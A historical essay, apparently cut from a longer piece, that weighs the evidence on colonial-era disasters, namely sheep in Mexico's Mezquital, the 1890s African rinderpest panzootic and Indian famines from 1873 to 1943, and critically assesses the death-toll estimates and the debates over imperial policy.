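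The rest of the decline can't be divided with any confidence between disease and hunger. Smallpox had swept the southeast around 1830, and perhaps in 1789, so the squatters met survivors of earlier epidemics. A family driven from its waterhole by gunfire might go to a sheep station for flour and catch influenza there. Syphilis and gonorrhoea, introduced by colonists, also left many women unable to have children, so part of the decline came from fewer births.

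### Mexico's Mezquital valley

In *A Plague of Sheep* (1994), the historian Elinor Melville similarly argued that Spanish sheep ruined the Valle del Mezquital, a dry region north of Mexico City where Otomí farmers irrigated their fields, in the sixteenth century. Grazing animals that enter a rich new pasture multiply until they eat the plants faster than they can regrow, and then their numbers crash. Melville estimated that the valley held nearly four million sheep in the 1570s. On her account, the sheep stripped the hillsides, rain carried away the soil, springs failed and thorny scrub replaced fields. Spaniards then took over the damaged land for large estates, and the Otomí lost the water and soil their farming depended on.

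She estimated the number of sheep by multiplying the number of grazing stations by an assumed flock size, so if the flocks were half that size, the total would also be halved. The geographers Karl and Elisabeth Butzer studied land grants and river sediments in the Bajío, a neighbouring region that also had many sheep, and found no comparable damage in the sixteenth century. They pointed out that herders moved their flocks between seasonal pastures, which gave the grass time to recover. In 1993 Sarah O'Hara and her colleagues examined mud from Lake Pátzcuaro, further west, and found that Indigenous farming had caused erosion at least as severe before the Spaniards came.

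Neither study was of the Mezquital, so they weaken Melville's general explanation more than her description of the valley. The timing is also a problem, because epidemics had already removed many of the farmers who maintained the terraces and canals, and hillsides can erode when terraces collapse, even without sheep. The epidemic of 1576 also struck when Melville thinks the flocks were at their largest. Sheep probably ruined fields that people still needed in some parts of the valley, and spread over fields whose owners were already dead in others.

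## Africa in the 1890s: cattle plague and famine

In the 1890s, rinderpest, a cattle virus that arrived with European armies, killed most of the livestock that people in much of eastern and southern Africa lived on. The virus did not make people ill, but probably at least hundreds of thousands died in the aftermath from hunger, from human diseases that were mostly already present, or in fights over the surviving animals.

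### A disease Europe had learned to control

Rinderpest was a close relative of measles. Cattle caught it from one another's breath, dung and discharges. Three to five days later they developed a high fever, sores in the mouth and bloody diarrhoea, and most died of dehydration. The historian Thaddeus Sunseri notes in EuropeNow that survivors were immune for life and that the virus could persist in uncooked meat and untreated hides.

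Anipedia's *Infectious Diseases of Livestock*, a veterinary textbook, puts death rates in severe cattle plague epidemics above 90 per cent. But where the virus was always present, infections could be too mild to notice. An army could therefore buy healthy-looking cattle in Asia and carry the disease to herds that had never been exposed to it.

Europeans knew the danger of rinderpest well. *The Rinderpest*, a letter Griscom wrote from London in January 1866, cites official returns for the outbreak then under way in Britain. Of 73,549 cattle attacked in seven months, only about one in eight had recovered. Europeans also knew how to stop the disease. *Decision Support for Mitigation of Livestock Disease* describes the methods the physician Giovanni Lancisi used in the pope's territories in 1715. Owners separated sick animals from healthy ones, killed the sick instead of treating them, buried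 the carcasses in deep pits and fumigated the shepherds' clothes.

When infected cattle reached the Red Sea coast, European veterinarians could not treat rinderpest, but they had known for generations how to contain it. In 1872 delegates from most European countries met in Vienna and agreed on rules for quarantine, disinfecting railway wagons and announcing outbreaks at once. By 1881 these controls had almost eliminated the disease from Europe. The delegates had rejected inoculation as dangerous, and outside Russia there seemed little need for a vaccine. Researchers did not establish that the cause was a virus until about 1900.

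### From Massawa to the Cape

On the usual account, the panzootic (an epidemic among animals that spreads across a continent or more) began with cattle that the Italian army imported to feed its troops at Massawa, in what is now Eritrea. *Explaining Famines in Ethiopian History* (Crummey, 2002) describes how the disease spread inland. In March 1888 the Ethiopian emperor, Yohannes IV, besieged an Italian garrison near the port. He gave up in April and marched south to deal with other enemies. His soldiers, unaware of the danger, took captured Italian cattle with them, and the disease spread through the highlands behind the army.

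Historians disagree about whether the landing took place in 1887, 1888 or 1889, and whether the cattle came from India, Arabia or southern Russia. Anipedia describes two rival accounts of how rinderpest arrived. British forces may have brought it up the Nile as far as Khartoum in 1884–85, or a German expedition may have brought it in 1889 by landing cattle from Aden and Bombay on the East African coast, against the advice of a veterinarian named Littlewood. In 1881 an American traveller saw many healthy herds of buffalo between the Nile and Massawa. Buffalo are extremely susceptible to rinderpest, so it had probably not reached the area by then, but the sighting is too early to show whether it arrived in 1884 or 1888.

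Ethiopian and European witnesses agree about the cattle that travelled with Yohannes, and the account that the plague entered through Massawa is fairly well supported for Ethiopia. It is less well supported for East Africa, where cattle imported by the Germans may have introduced the disease separately. In every version, a European army imported Asian cattle for a campaign, so rivalry between empires was part of the cause.

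The disease spread the 8,000 kilometres from Massawa to Dakar, on the Atlantic, within three years. It reached Kenya and Tanzania by 1891 and the north end of Lake Malawi in July 1892. Van Onselen's *Reactions to Rinderpest in Southern Africa 1896-97* quotes a traveller who that October found dead and dying game all around him near Lake Mweru, in present-day Zambia. The Zambezi River then held the disease back for more than three years.

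Rinderpest appeared south of the Zambezi in February 1896 and at Bulawayo, in present-day Zimbabwe, in March. It then spread about 20 miles (32 kilometres) a day, because nearly all trade in the region moved by ox-wagon and sick oxen carried the virus along the roads. It reached Kimberley by October and the Orange River, the northern limit of the old Cape Colony, by December. In November 1897 it was killing game on Cecil Rhodes's estate at Cape Town.

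For eight years nobody in authority firmly identified the disease as rinderpest. Africa had few veterinarians, and travellers confused it with anthrax, foot-and-mouth disease or pleuropneumonia, a lung disease of cattle. The deaths of buffalo and antelope also misled them, since Europeans did not think of rinderpest as a disease of wild animals. Sunseri adds that new colonial governments had little money, disliked restricting trade and often thought African cattle hardly worth saving. Charles Gray, a trained veterinarian working as a telegraph operator, diagnosed rinderpest in March 1896.

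### How dead cattle led to dead people

Herding families lived largely on milk, which stopped when the cows died. In an ordinary bad year they could trade a few animals for grain. Cattle also served as savings and as bridewealth, the payment a husband's family made to his wife's. Families lent cattle to friends, who would owe them help later. These arrangements protected people well against a local drought, because somebody elsewhere still had cattle, but they failed when almost everyone lost their herds at once.

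Farmers who ploughed with oxen could no longer plant enough. Oxen had also carried food, so without them places with good harvests could not easily supply places with poor ones. Pack oxen had delivered grain to the oases of the Sahara, for example. Oxen had also driven the irrigation wheels along the Nile in Sudan.

In southern Africa people found they could safely eat the dead animals, and for a while they had more meat than usual. Milk, grain and seed ran short over the next months. By then many families had left home to look for food, and smallpox spread easily among them. Africans had long known smallpox, so this was not a virgin-soil epidemic like the ones in sixteenth-century Mexico.

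### The Ethiopian famine of 1888–92

Ethiopia was especially exposed because its highland farmers relied on the ox plough, whereas most farmers further south used hoes. Estimates of its cattle losses go as high as 90 or 95 per cent, though the highest mountains and the Somali lands in the east lost fewer animals. Aläqa Lämma, a church scholar who lived through the famine, recalled that it happened because people had nothing to plough with and the land lay fallow.

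Crummey used dated letters to trace the famine's course. Catholics on the Eritrean plateau were going hungry by about October 1888. In May 1889 all the cattle in northern Shewa, in the centre of the country, were dead, but Lämma remembered that there was no famine there yet. Famine came after that year's rains, and starving crowds gathered around the capital of the new emperor, Menilek II. A small Protestant community near Gondar lost 177 members between May and October 1890. People were still starving in 1892.

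The delay and the timing of the famine's end are both reasons to doubt that the loss of oxen alone caused it. According to an estimate that Crummey cites, a herd cut to a tenth of its size takes twelve years to recover to half and seventeen to recover fully. This implies growth of about 14 per cent a year, so in 1892 Ethiopia would still have had less than a fifth of its former cattle. Yet the general famine ended around then. Some farmers ploughed with horses, donkeys and mules, which rinderpest did not affect, and there were presumably fewer people left to feed. Locusts and army worms had also destroyed crops in several regions, which helps explain why the hunger lasted so long.

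Drought may have contributed to the famine in the north. One of the earliest letters mentions a lack of rain, and Nile flood records suggest that 1888 was the driest year in the Ethiopian highlands between 1871 and 1899. Lämma, who was further south, insisted that the rain had been regular. Both accounts could be right, because the letter describes Eritrea, outside the part of the highlands that feeds the Blue Nile. Years of civil and foreign war had also left farmers with smaller reserves. Whatever the causes, the country had less food, unlike in famines where food was available but people could not afford it.

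Many writers, Sunseri among them, state that a third of Ethiopia's people died. The standard study, Pankhurst's *The Great Ethiopian Famine of 1888-1892* (1966), drew on missionaries' letters, Italian reports and interviews with Lämma. The fraction appears to come from impressions in sources like these. Nobody had counted the population before the famine, and Ethiopia held its first national census in 1984. Foreign witnesses mostly lived at ports, missions and the royal capital, where starving people gathered, and could not tell whether the inhabitants of an empty village had died or fled. Observers said many of the sick had cholera or typhus, and one British official suspected "starvation fever".

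A third of the population may have died, and some districts may have lost more. But Crummey, who re-examined the evidence, gives no figure for the share who died nationally. As with Mexico in 1519, even a reliable fraction would not give a death toll without a figure for the starting population.

### The Maasai

The Maasai of present-day Kenya and northern Tanzania lived almost entirely from their herds. Pleuropneumonia had already killed many of their cattle in the 1880s. According to Old Africa's *Rinderpest Brings Disaster in the 1890s*, Maasai raiders brought animals infected with rinderpest back from the coast at the end of 1890, and within months the herds around Loitokitok, near Mount Kilimanjaro, were gone. The raiders attacked the neighbouring Kamba to replace the lost cattle, but the Kamba's cattle were sick too.

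Smallpox followed among the Maasai in 1892. The historian Richard Waller's 1988 essay on these years is titled *Emutai*, a Maasai word for the destruction. Families split up, and many people sought refuge with farming neighbours such as the Kikuyu, sometimes leaving women and children with them in return for food. Sections of the Maasai raided one another for the remaining livestock. The raiding contributed to a war between the brothers Lenana and Sendeyo, who both claimed to succeed their father as chief ritual leader.

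The usual estimate, that two-thirds of the Maasai died, comes from the Austrian explorer Oscar Baumann, who travelled through the region in 1892 and described people too weak to walk. He saw only part of the country, in the worst year. Some Maasai had left Maasailand and survived by farming among the Kikuyu, and some of these refugees returned once they had cattle again. Very many Maasai certainly died, but two-thirds may be closer to the share who died or gave up herding than to the share who died.

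Figures for animal deaths are not much more reliable. The estimate that Tanganyika (mainland Tanzania) lost 90 per cent of its cattle and half its wild animals came from a single German lieutenant, according to an extract by the historian Juhani Koponen in ntz.info's *Smallpox*. Koponen thinks it may still be roughly right.

### Fences, shooting and inoculation in southern Africa

Southern Africa had more warning and more resources, but the Cape government, warned in 1892, did almost nothing until 1896. It then followed the British method of quarantine and slaughter. Officials stopped cattle traffic, shot infected herds and healthy animals that had been near them, and disinfected travellers. They set aside more than £600,000, a tenth of the government's annual spending, for a sanitary corridor along the Orange River with a fence about 1,600 kilometres long.

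The barrier held for about four months. Anipedia repeats a story that a drover carried the virus across in March 1897, wearing trousers he had found in a sack of meat.

Shooting the herds also failed, partly because officials at first paid no compensation, which gave owners a strong reason to hide sick animals. Armed white farmers sometimes threatened the veterinarians. In Bechuanaland, roughly present-day Botswana and the adjoining part of South Africa, Chief Molala asked the Cape's chief veterinarian, Duncan Hutcheon, "can you do nothing but kill?" The controls were also harsher for Africans. White farmers often spread the virus as they travelled and traded, but only Africans had to be fully dipped in disinfectant.

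The failure of these measures led governments to look for a vaccine. The German bacteriologist Robert Koch reached Kimberley in December 1896 and began testing a remedy that Boer farmers already used, injecting healthy cattle with bile from animals that had died of the disease. His version saved many cattle, but it was unreliable and could spread the virus. Arnold Theiler and Herbert Watkins-Pitchford developed a better method, injecting live virus together with serum from recovered animals, but the serum was scarce and slow to produce. By 1897 the new treatments had cut deaths to below 20 per cent in some herds.

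| Territory | Share of cattle lost |
|---|---|
| Matabeleland (western Zimbabwe) | 90% |
| Transkei | about 90% |
| Transvaal | 64% |
| Natal | 46% |
| Cape Colony, excluding the Transkei and Pondoland | 35% |

These figures come from Van Onselen and Anipedia, and the Transvaal figure includes animals that officials shot. Phoofolo (2003), in *Face to Face with Famine*, puts the loss among African-owned herds across the region at over 95 per cent. The gap is partly due to who owned the cattle, since many of the animals that survived in the Cape were in settler districts, where serum was available and owners accepted it.

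Hunger was severe in places. Transport charges rose as much as tenfold, which raised food prices. Many people starved in Bechuanaland, and *White man's disease, black man's peril* (2015) finds that the effects there lasted until the end of the century, long after the cattle had stopped dying. In German South West Africa, now Namibia, the Herero had already lost their milk supply when malaria reached them.

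Far fewer people seem to have died in southern Africa than in Ethiopia. The Basotho, in present-day Lesotho, ploughed with ponies. Some families had cash and bought grain, and in parts of the Cape Africans paid their hut tax in full. Railways could bring food to some districts, and people without cattle could earn wages. Wage work kept many of them alive, but it also drew them into a labour system they had been trying to avoid.

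### Did rinderpest cause sleeping sickness?

Tsetse flies carry parasites called trypanosomes, which cause sleeping sickness in people and a similar wasting disease in cattle. In *The Role of the Trypanosomiases in African Ecology* (1971), the entomologist John Ford argued that African societies controlled the flies before colonial rule. Farmers cleared bush, herders burned and grazed the grass, and hunters reduced the number of wild animals on which many tsetse feed. The flies remained in a belt of wilderness around each settled area. People and cattle near its edge were occasionally bitten, which Ford thought gave them some resistance.

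On his account, rinderpest and the famines that followed broke this arrangement. With fewer cattle and people, bush grew over pastures and fields. Wild animals recovered faster than the cattle herds, and the flies spread with them into land that had been open. New cattle then died of the fly-borne disease, so grazing could not push the bush back, and people living nearby caught sleeping sickness. Colonial officials made this worse by moving villagers away and giving up still more land to game.

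Some of this sequence has good support. At Lake Manyara in Tanzania, the ecologists Herbert Prins and Henk van der Jeugd (1993) found a stand of acacias that had all started growing at about the time of the panzootic, which is consistent with the sudden death of the animals that ate seedlings. But the immediate effect on tsetse flies was the opposite of what Ford described. The flies lost their food when the game died and apparently vanished from many parts of southern Africa. His argument therefore applies only where game later returned before people and cattle did.

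Tsetse flies had also kept cattle out of a broad belt of western and central Africa long before 1888. An article in the Mail & Guardian greatly overstates the change by describing thriving kingdoms before rinderpest and bush afterwards.

The worst epidemic of sleeping sickness broke out in Uganda in 1901. *Sleeping Sickness Epidemics and Colonial Responses in East and Central Africa, 1900–1940* puts the death toll at more than 200,000 by 1905, a third of the people on the shores and islands of Lake Victoria. It describes a connection with rinderpest as probable, but also cites the growth of trade and migration under colonial rule. Many historians dispute an older theory that Henry Morton Stanley's expedition brought the parasite from the Congo in the late 1880s.

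Ford's explanation does not fit Uganda well. The area was densely populated, and the flies there lived in thickets beside the water, so they did not need abandoned pasture. In 2004 Eric Fèvre and his colleagues argued from the rapid course of the illness that many patients had the East African form of the parasite, which cattle can carry. If they are right, herders who bought new stock after rinderpest might have helped to spread the parasite. Rinderpest may well have contributed to the epidemic, but the evidence does not justify adding all 200,000 deaths to its toll.

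### Conquest without a plan

Colonial officials noticed that the losses had helped them. Frederick Lugard, who had worked for the British company in East Africa, wrote in 1893 that rinderpest had humbled the pastoral peoples: "The advent of the white man had not else been so peaceful." The Maasai had been the strongest military power in their region, but in the mid-1890s the Maasai leader Lenana allied himself with the British. Business Daily's *The massacre that made Maasai loyal to imperialists* argues that he had no other way to save his weakened people. Maasai warriors joined British expeditions against neighbouring groups and took part of their pay in captured cattle.

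In South Africa, the loss of cattle pushed men into wage work, including building the railway to Rhodesia. One official wrote that African poverty had "not been without very beneficial results", because it had taught people to work. From the Congo to the Cape, many Africans believed that Europeans had spread the disease on purpose.

Nothing in the record supports that belief, and Europeans had much to lose from the disease. It ruined white farmers, crippled transport and cost the Cape government over a million pounds to fight. The mining company De Beers, which needed African labour, helped pay for Koch's research. In Rhodesia, the shooting of healthy cattle helped provoke the Ndebele uprising of 1896, which threatened the colony's survival. Officials were slow to act while the disease killed African herds north of the Zambezi, but spent heavily once it threatened European herds.

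Hunger did not always lead to conquest. The Italians moved onto the Eritrean plateau while its people were starving and declared a colony there in 1890. But when they pushed further into Ethiopia, Menilek's army destroyed their main force at Adwa in March 1896, less than four years after the famine.

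## India from 1873 to 1902: drought, markets and famine relief

British officials in India were better equipped to handle a food crisis than the new colonial governments of eastern Africa, because they had railways, telegraphs and district offices with experience of earlier famines. In 1874 they imported enough rice to keep nearly everyone in Bihar alive. In southern India three years later, the same government left the food supply to merchants and cut rations on its relief works, and at least five million people died.

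### Burmese rice for Bihar, 1873–74

In 1866, famine killed perhaps a million people in Orissa, on the east coast. Roy (2016), in *Were Indian Famines ‘Natural’ Or ‘Manmade’?*, notes that local officials persistently refused to import food. They posted the price of rice in different markets and hoped that traders would send more to those where prices were higher.

When the rains failed in Bihar in 1873, the government imported rice itself rather than wait for traders to do so. Richard Temple, who took charge of the relief and soon became lieutenant-governor of Bengal (which then included Bihar), brought in about 450,000 tons from Burma for 40 million rupees. Organizing the relief cost another 22.5 million rupees. The relief provided about 300 million daily rations, enough for a million people for ten months.

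The relief operation did not run smoothly. Writing from north Bihar in March 1874, a correspondent for The Spectator's *The Famine in Bengal* feared that officials were so busy importing and moving grain that they were neglecting to hand it out. By June, The Spectator reported that half the people in parts of Champaran, Tirhut and Bhagalpur were living on government grain. According to the Environment & Society Portal's *Government response*, few people, if any, died in the famine.

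The drought was milder than officials had feared, and 100,000 tons of grain were left over, enough to feed a million people a pound a day for seven months. Temple took the criticism that followed to heart. Other British officials attacked him for extravagance, and *The Economist* complained that he had taught Indians to think the government had a duty to keep them alive.

### The famine of 1876–78

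Much of southern India depends on two rainy seasons, the summer monsoon and the northeast monsoon of October to December. The Wire Science reports that the northeast monsoons of 1874 to 1876 together brought 37 per cent less rain than normal. The summer monsoon of 1876 also failed across much of the Deccan, and the drought spread to parts of the north in 1877. Roy's *Colonialism did not cause the Indian famines* describes 1877 as India's driest year between 1871 and 1978, with rainfall 30 per cent below average.

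Drought stopped farm work, so labourers lost their wages just as grain became expensive. The economic historian Lilian Knowles called such famines "agricultural lockouts".

At first the government of Madras, the province that covered much of the south, bought grain itself. The journalist William Digby lived through the famine, and the contents list of his history, *Famine Campaign in Southern India*, mentions a rumour that exaggerated the government's 30,000 tons to 300,000. The Government of India objected to the purchases. Its head, the viceroy Lord Lytton, was in Delhi in January 1877 to celebrate Queen Victoria's new title, Empress of India. He met his advisers there, and they agreed to send Temple south.

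Lytton had forbidden any attempt to reduce the price of food. The theory was that people would eat less and merchants would bring in more grain if prices were high, while government purchases would deter the merchants. Merchants did bring large amounts of rice to Madras, but labourers without wages could not afford it.

Merchants also continued to export grain. The historian Mike Davis reports in *Late Victorian Holocausts* (2001) that they shipped a record 320,000 tons of wheat to Europe in 1877–78. That would have supplied about two million people with a pound a day for a year. It was far too little to end the famine, but it could have saved a great many people if the government had bought it and moved it south.

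Temple reduced the relief ration for a working man to a pound of grain a day plus a small cash payment. The Historical Association's *Lesson 5 Handout* puts this "Temple wage" at 1,600 calories, about what a pound of rice contains. A man doing heavy labour needs roughly twice as much, and people on relief had to break stones, dig and build roads. Officials sent many applicants to camps far from their homes to discourage anyone who could manage without help. The labour and distance requirements saved money but kept out people too weak to walk or work.

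W. R. Cornish, the sanitary commissioner of Madras, protested that the ration was too small, and the province raised it in the spring of 1877. Sullivan and Hickel repeat Davis's description of the relief centres as "extermination camps" with mortality of 94 per cent. That figure is an annual rate projected from a single month, in which about 8 per cent of the people in the camps died. This is still a terrible rate, although some of those people were probably close to death when they arrived.

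Lytton opposed public fundraising at first, but donors in Britain and the colonies later gave about 8 million rupees for famine relief, and Digby himself helped to run the fund in Madras. A general ban on private charity therefore cannot have been in force throughout the famine, although Sullivan and Hickel write that Lytton outlawed it.

### Estimating the deaths of 1876–78

Lehigh University's *Representing Famine* gives a death toll of 6 to 10 million. The Famine Commission, a government inquiry that reported in 1880, estimated about 5.25 million deaths in the British provinces alone. Digby estimated 10.3 million, and the demographer Arup Maharatna estimates 8.2 million.

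One method of estimating famine deaths starts from registered deaths and corrects for unregistered ones, as in the estimates for Bengal in 1943. For the 1870s this correction is large and uncertain, because village headmen and watchmen kept the registers and many of them were starving or had left. The other method compares the censuses of 1871 and 1881. In Mysore, a princely state then run by British officials, the population fell from about 5.06 million to 4.19 million.

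| Growth assumed for Mysore without a famine | Expected population in 1881 (millions) | Shortfall (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5.06 | 0.87 |
| 0.5% a year | 5.31 | 1.13 |
| 1% a year | 5.58 | 1.40 |

The shortfall includes migration and missing births as well as deaths. The 1871 census probably missed some people, which would make the true loss larger.

### How the Famine Codes worked

The Famine Commission concluded that drought had caused every major famine. It rejected the view, which some officials took from the economist Thomas Malthus, that famine was a natural check on overpopulation and that governments could not or should not prevent it. The Commission recommended more irrigation and a permanent system of relief. However, most of the new canals went to regions with snow-fed rivers, and Roy points out that some of these regions were not especially prone to famine.

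From 1883 the provinces adopted Famine Codes, manuals that told officials what to do at each stage of a crisis. District officers watched for warning signs such as rising prices, scarce credit, thefts of grain and people wandering in search of work. (Officials in Bengal had drawn up tables of famine warnings for each district as early as 1874.) If the signs grew worse, the officers opened "test works", which offered hard labour for low pay. If few people came, the officers concluded that most families could still cope. If crowds came, the province declared a famine and opened larger works.

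Wages on these works rose with the price of grain, so a day's pay always bought roughly the same amount of food. People who could not work received free food or money once an official had listed them. Farmers could apply for loans and for a delay in paying land tax. The Codes therefore treated famine as a loss of income as well as of crops, an idea Amartya Sen later developed in his theory of entitlement. But they left trade to merchants, without price limits or a ban on exports.

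### Why so many people died in 1896–97 and 1899–1900

The monsoon failed again in 1896 and 1899, and Roy puts the rainfall deficit at about 25 per cent in each year. Relief reached many more people than before, over four million at the peak in 1897 and about six million in 1900. But Davis lists estimates of 6.1 to 19 million deaths for 1896 to 1902. The highest estimate, which *The Lancet* published in 1901, covers the whole decade before that year's census.

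Officials often learned of a crisis too late. A revenue officer could visit only a few dozen villages near his station, and far fewer in the rainy season, when minor roads became almost impassable. He had no reliable way to measure a harvest. Many officers did not realize that crops had failed until months later, when starving people from other districts began to appear on the roads.

Relief also varied in quality. The economist Tamoghna Halder finds in *Colonialism and the Indian Famines* (Developing Economics, 2023) that districts applied the Codes fairly uniformly but provinces did not. Davis describes officials in Bombay cutting the pay of people who were too weak to finish their tasks. Lord Curzon, viceroy from 1899, warned against "prodigal philanthropy" and tightened the tests for relief. Many of the places worst affected in 1899–1900 were princely states, whose Indian rulers had limited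 funds and were not bound by the British Codes.

Food alone could not have prevented all the deaths. In the Central Provinces, for example, many people died of malaria after the rains returned. Cholera spread through shared water and crowded relief camps. Roy stresses that upper-caste Hindus often kept lower castes away from safe wells for fear of ritual pollution, and that this discrimination became extreme during droughts. Plague also reached Bombay in 1896.

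### Droughts with and without famine

In *Drought and Famine in India, 1870-2016* (2019), the hydrologist Vimal Mishra and his colleagues studied how closely famine followed drought. Crops depend on water in the soil, which nobody measured in the nineteenth century, so the researchers used a computer model to estimate it from weather-station records. They ranked droughts by severity, area and duration.

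"Drought and Famine in India, 1870–2016" identifies seven major drought periods and six major famines. Five of the famines (1873–74, 1876, 1877, 1896–97 and 1899) coincided with dry soil, but the Bengal famine of 1943 did not. Only two of the drought periods, 1876–82 and 1895–1900, brought famine. Of the other five, two came under British rule, beginning in 1908 and 1937, and three came after independence in 1947.

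Drought was therefore nearly necessary for the famines of this period, but not sufficient. The list also counts both 1873–74 and 1877 as famines, although their death tolls differed vastly. Soil moisture can help explain why a harvest failed, but not that difference in deaths.

Even moderate droughts could be dangerous. Mongabay-India's *Most famines in South India under British rule due to minor rainfall* (2021) describes research that compared reconstructed rainfall with more than 200 years of British records. Famines in the drier parts of the south followed an average rainfall deficit of only 14 per cent, within the normal range of variation. Roy's figure of 30 per cent is for 1877 alone, the year after famine began in Madras. The average may include a few much drier years, and annual totals do not show whether rain came too late for planting. Still, if ordinary dry years were enough to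 start famines, farmers must have had very small reserves.

### What the railways changed

The economic historian Michelle McAlpin argued in *Subject to Famine* (1983) that famines in western India ended mainly because railways made it cheaper to bring in grain. Indian nationalists had argued the opposite. Mahatma Gandhi, for example, thought railways made famine more frequent because people sold their grain to distant buyers who paid more.

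Burgess and Donaldson (2010), in *Can Openness Mitigate the Effects of Weather Shocks?*, tested these claims on 125 British-ruled districts between 1875 and 1919. They used a historian's survey of official reports to rate each district every year from 0 (no food scarcity) to 3 (severe famine). They then compared the effect of low rainfall before and after a railway reached the district, controlling for permanent differences between districts and for anything that affected the whole country in the same year.

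The estimates imply that half a metre less rain tripled the odds of a worse famine rating in a district without a railway. After the railway arrived, the same shortfall raised the odds by only about 20 per cent, an increase that could be due to chance. The result held when the model allowed the effect of rainfall to change steadily over time, as it might have if public health or relief was improving everywhere.

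A later study, *Can Openness to Trade Reduce Income Volatility?* (Burgess and Donaldson, 2012), used registered deaths from 1870 to 1930 instead of famine ratings. Again, the effect of rainfall on deaths almost disappeared after the railway came. Local food prices also stopped depending on local rain, which suggests that trade was responsible.

This is strong evidence against Gandhi's view as a general rule, although railways may have drained grain from particular districts. Railways could also have reduced deaths by making relief easier to deliver, and the studies do not fully separate that effect from the effect of trade. A railway was not enough by itself. A line between Bombay and Madras had crossed the Deccan since 1871, but people with no income could not buy the grain it carried. The government built many lines for military reasons, so their effect on famine was largely a by-product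 too.

### The dispute over imperial policy

Davis argues that drought turned into mass death because British rulers put free trade, low spending and tax collection ahead of people's lives. *Capitalism and extreme poverty* (Sullivan and Hickel, 2023) adds that long-term extraction had impoverished Indians before the droughts. Britain used Indian taxes to buy Indian exports, so India received little in return, and tariffs damaged Indian manufacturing. In 1902 the economist Romesh Chunder Dutt estimated that the goods leaving India each year could have fed 25 million people.

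Roy answers that the state lacked the means to prevent the famines. Even in 1931, taxes were only about 3 per cent of national income, and much of the money went to the army. In Developing Economics' *Colonialism and Indian Famines* (2023), he argues that historians cannot test claims about what colonial officers privately thought. He also points out that peacetime famines largely ended after 1900, though British rule lasted until 1947. In his view, the government had learned to collect crop and weather data, control epidemics and organize relief. In *Famines in India*, he gives even more weight to wells and other water supply improvements.

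Famines ended under British rule, which is a good argument against the idea that colonial rule by itself made famine inevitable. It does not show that the particular policies of 1877 were blameless. Roy thinks a single cause should explain both the famines and their disappearance, but a famine may require drought, poverty and weak relief together, in which case removing any one of them could prevent it. Halder attributes part of the improvement to a gradual change in attitude as officials who accepted Malthus's ideas lost influence. The Famine Codes are written evidence that policy changed, whatever officials privately thought.

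Roy also asks why the north was spared if colonial rule was to blame. The census partly supports him: the north's population grew between 1871 and 1901, while the population of the south and west fell in the 1870s. But he overstates this when he writes that the northern plains had no famine in the nineteenth century, since his own 2016 paper mentions one there in 1837. Sullivan and Hickel also cite more than 1.2 million deaths in the North-Western Provinces, Oudh and neighbouring parts of Punjab during the drought of 1877, and the famine of 1896–97 began in Bundelkhand, in north-central India.

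Both sides draw on a 1987 study of food exports by the economist Martin Ravallion, who found that exports fell after bad harvests, so trade helped to stabilize the amount of food in India. Roy thinks this refutes the nationalists. But Halder quotes Ravallion's warning that exports responded sluggishly, which "considerably diminished" the benefit in the short run. A famine can kill people within months, so a slow response may be little help.

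Comparisons with earlier rulers are less useful. Sullivan and Hickel quote the Famine Commission's own account of a Mughal emperor who opened his treasury, gave away grain and cut taxes. Roy replies that court writers had reason to flatter their patrons, and that nobody recorded how many people such relief saved. *Famines and likelihood of consecutive megadroughts in India* counts twenty major famines between 1200 and 1945, so famine certainly predates British rule, but surviving records are too poor to show whether it was less deadly then.

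### Where the figure of 165 million comes from

Sullivan and Hickel estimate 50 to 165 million excess deaths, but their count begins in 1881 and so leaves out the famine of 1876–78. They calculated the lower total using India's death rate in the 1880s as the baseline, and the higher one using 27.18 deaths per 1,000 a year, the average for England in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries.

| Decade | Deaths per 1,000 a year | Excess deaths, Indian baseline (millions) | Excess deaths, English baseline (millions) |
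|---|---|---|---|
| 1881–90 | 37.2 | none | 27 |
| 1891–1900 | 44.6 | 21 | 49 |
| 1901–10 | 39.9 | 8 | 37 |
| 1911–20 | 44.2 | 21 | 52 |
| Total | | 50 | 165 |

Measured against the Indian baseline, the 1890s, for example, had 7.4 excess deaths per 1,000 people a year, or 21 million over the decade in a population of about 285 million. The 100 million in the title of Al Jazeera's article lies between the two totals.

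The choice of England is based on work by the economic historian Robert Allen, who used wage records to argue that Indian living standards around 1600 were similar to those in parts of western Europe. Roy objects that most of these wages come from the northern plains, and that employers hired and paid people differently in later centuries. Halder replies that other researchers have compiled wages for the south. Even if wages were equal, death rates may still have differed, because India had more malaria than England. Roy also notes that demographers generally believe India's population barely grew before British rule. If birth rates were high, as they were later, death rates must have been high too.

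The English baseline is therefore very doubtful. The Indian one is more defensible, but the 50 million excess deaths it gives include many that famine did not cause. The influenza of 1918 may have killed as many as 20 million people, which would account for nearly all of the excess deaths in the last decade. The drought famines occurred mainly in the 1890s, and the 21 million excess deaths in that decade also include deaths from plague and from diseases that spread outside the famine districts.

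### What officials knew in 1877

Lytton's officials could certainly have foreseen that very many people would die, although they could not have predicted how many. They had watched people starve in Orissa while they waited for traders to bring in grain, and had seen government rice keep people alive in Bihar. Cornish had told them that the new ration was too small. However, they could not forecast the monsoon, and nobody yet knew that mosquitoes carry malaria.

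Repeating the Bihar operation in the south would have been much harder. The famine of 1876–78 affected about 58 million people, compared with 21 million in Bihar, and it lasted longer. Drought had also killed many of the oxen that could have carried grain from the railways to the villages. At the Bihar rate of about 3 rupees per person, relief would have cost about 170 million rupees a year, roughly 30 per cent of the government's annual revenue.

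That would have been expensive but probably not impossible, since governments can borrow in an emergency. In November 1878 Lytton invaded Afghanistan, and the war cost nearly 200 million rupees. A larger ration for people already in the camps would have cost far less than either, but Temple had cut the ration to save money.

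## Bengal in 1943: famine in wartime

India had gone more than forty years without a major famine when rice began to run out in Bengal. Relief under the Famine Codes had worked well enough in smaller droughts, because traders could bring in grain once people had money to buy it. By 1943 the war had disrupted that trade. Most estimates of the death toll are between 1.5 million and 3.8 million, in a province of about 60 million people.

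### How the crisis developed

Japanese troops took Rangoon, the capital of Burma, in March 1942. Bengal had imported only a small part of its rice from Burma, but Ceylon and western India relied on Burmese rice, and their merchants now came to Bengal instead. The Famine Inquiry Commission's *Report on Bengal*, based on an official investigation in 1944–45, shows the effect on trade. Bengal imported 296,000 tons more rice than it exported in the first seven months of 1941, but exported 185,000 tons more than it imported in the same months of 1942.

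British commanders expected a Japanese invasion and wanted to deny the invaders food and transport. From April 1942 government agents bought up to 40,000 tons of rice in three coastal districts. On 1 May the Bengal government ordered boats that could carry more than ten people out of much of the delta, where people and goods travelled mainly by water. Of 66,563 registered boats, about 46,000 had gone by the end of November. The army took some and officials destroyed or sank others, but most either left to work elsewhere or went to government "reception" stations, where nobody maintained them. Owners received compensation, but many fishermen lost their livelihoods.

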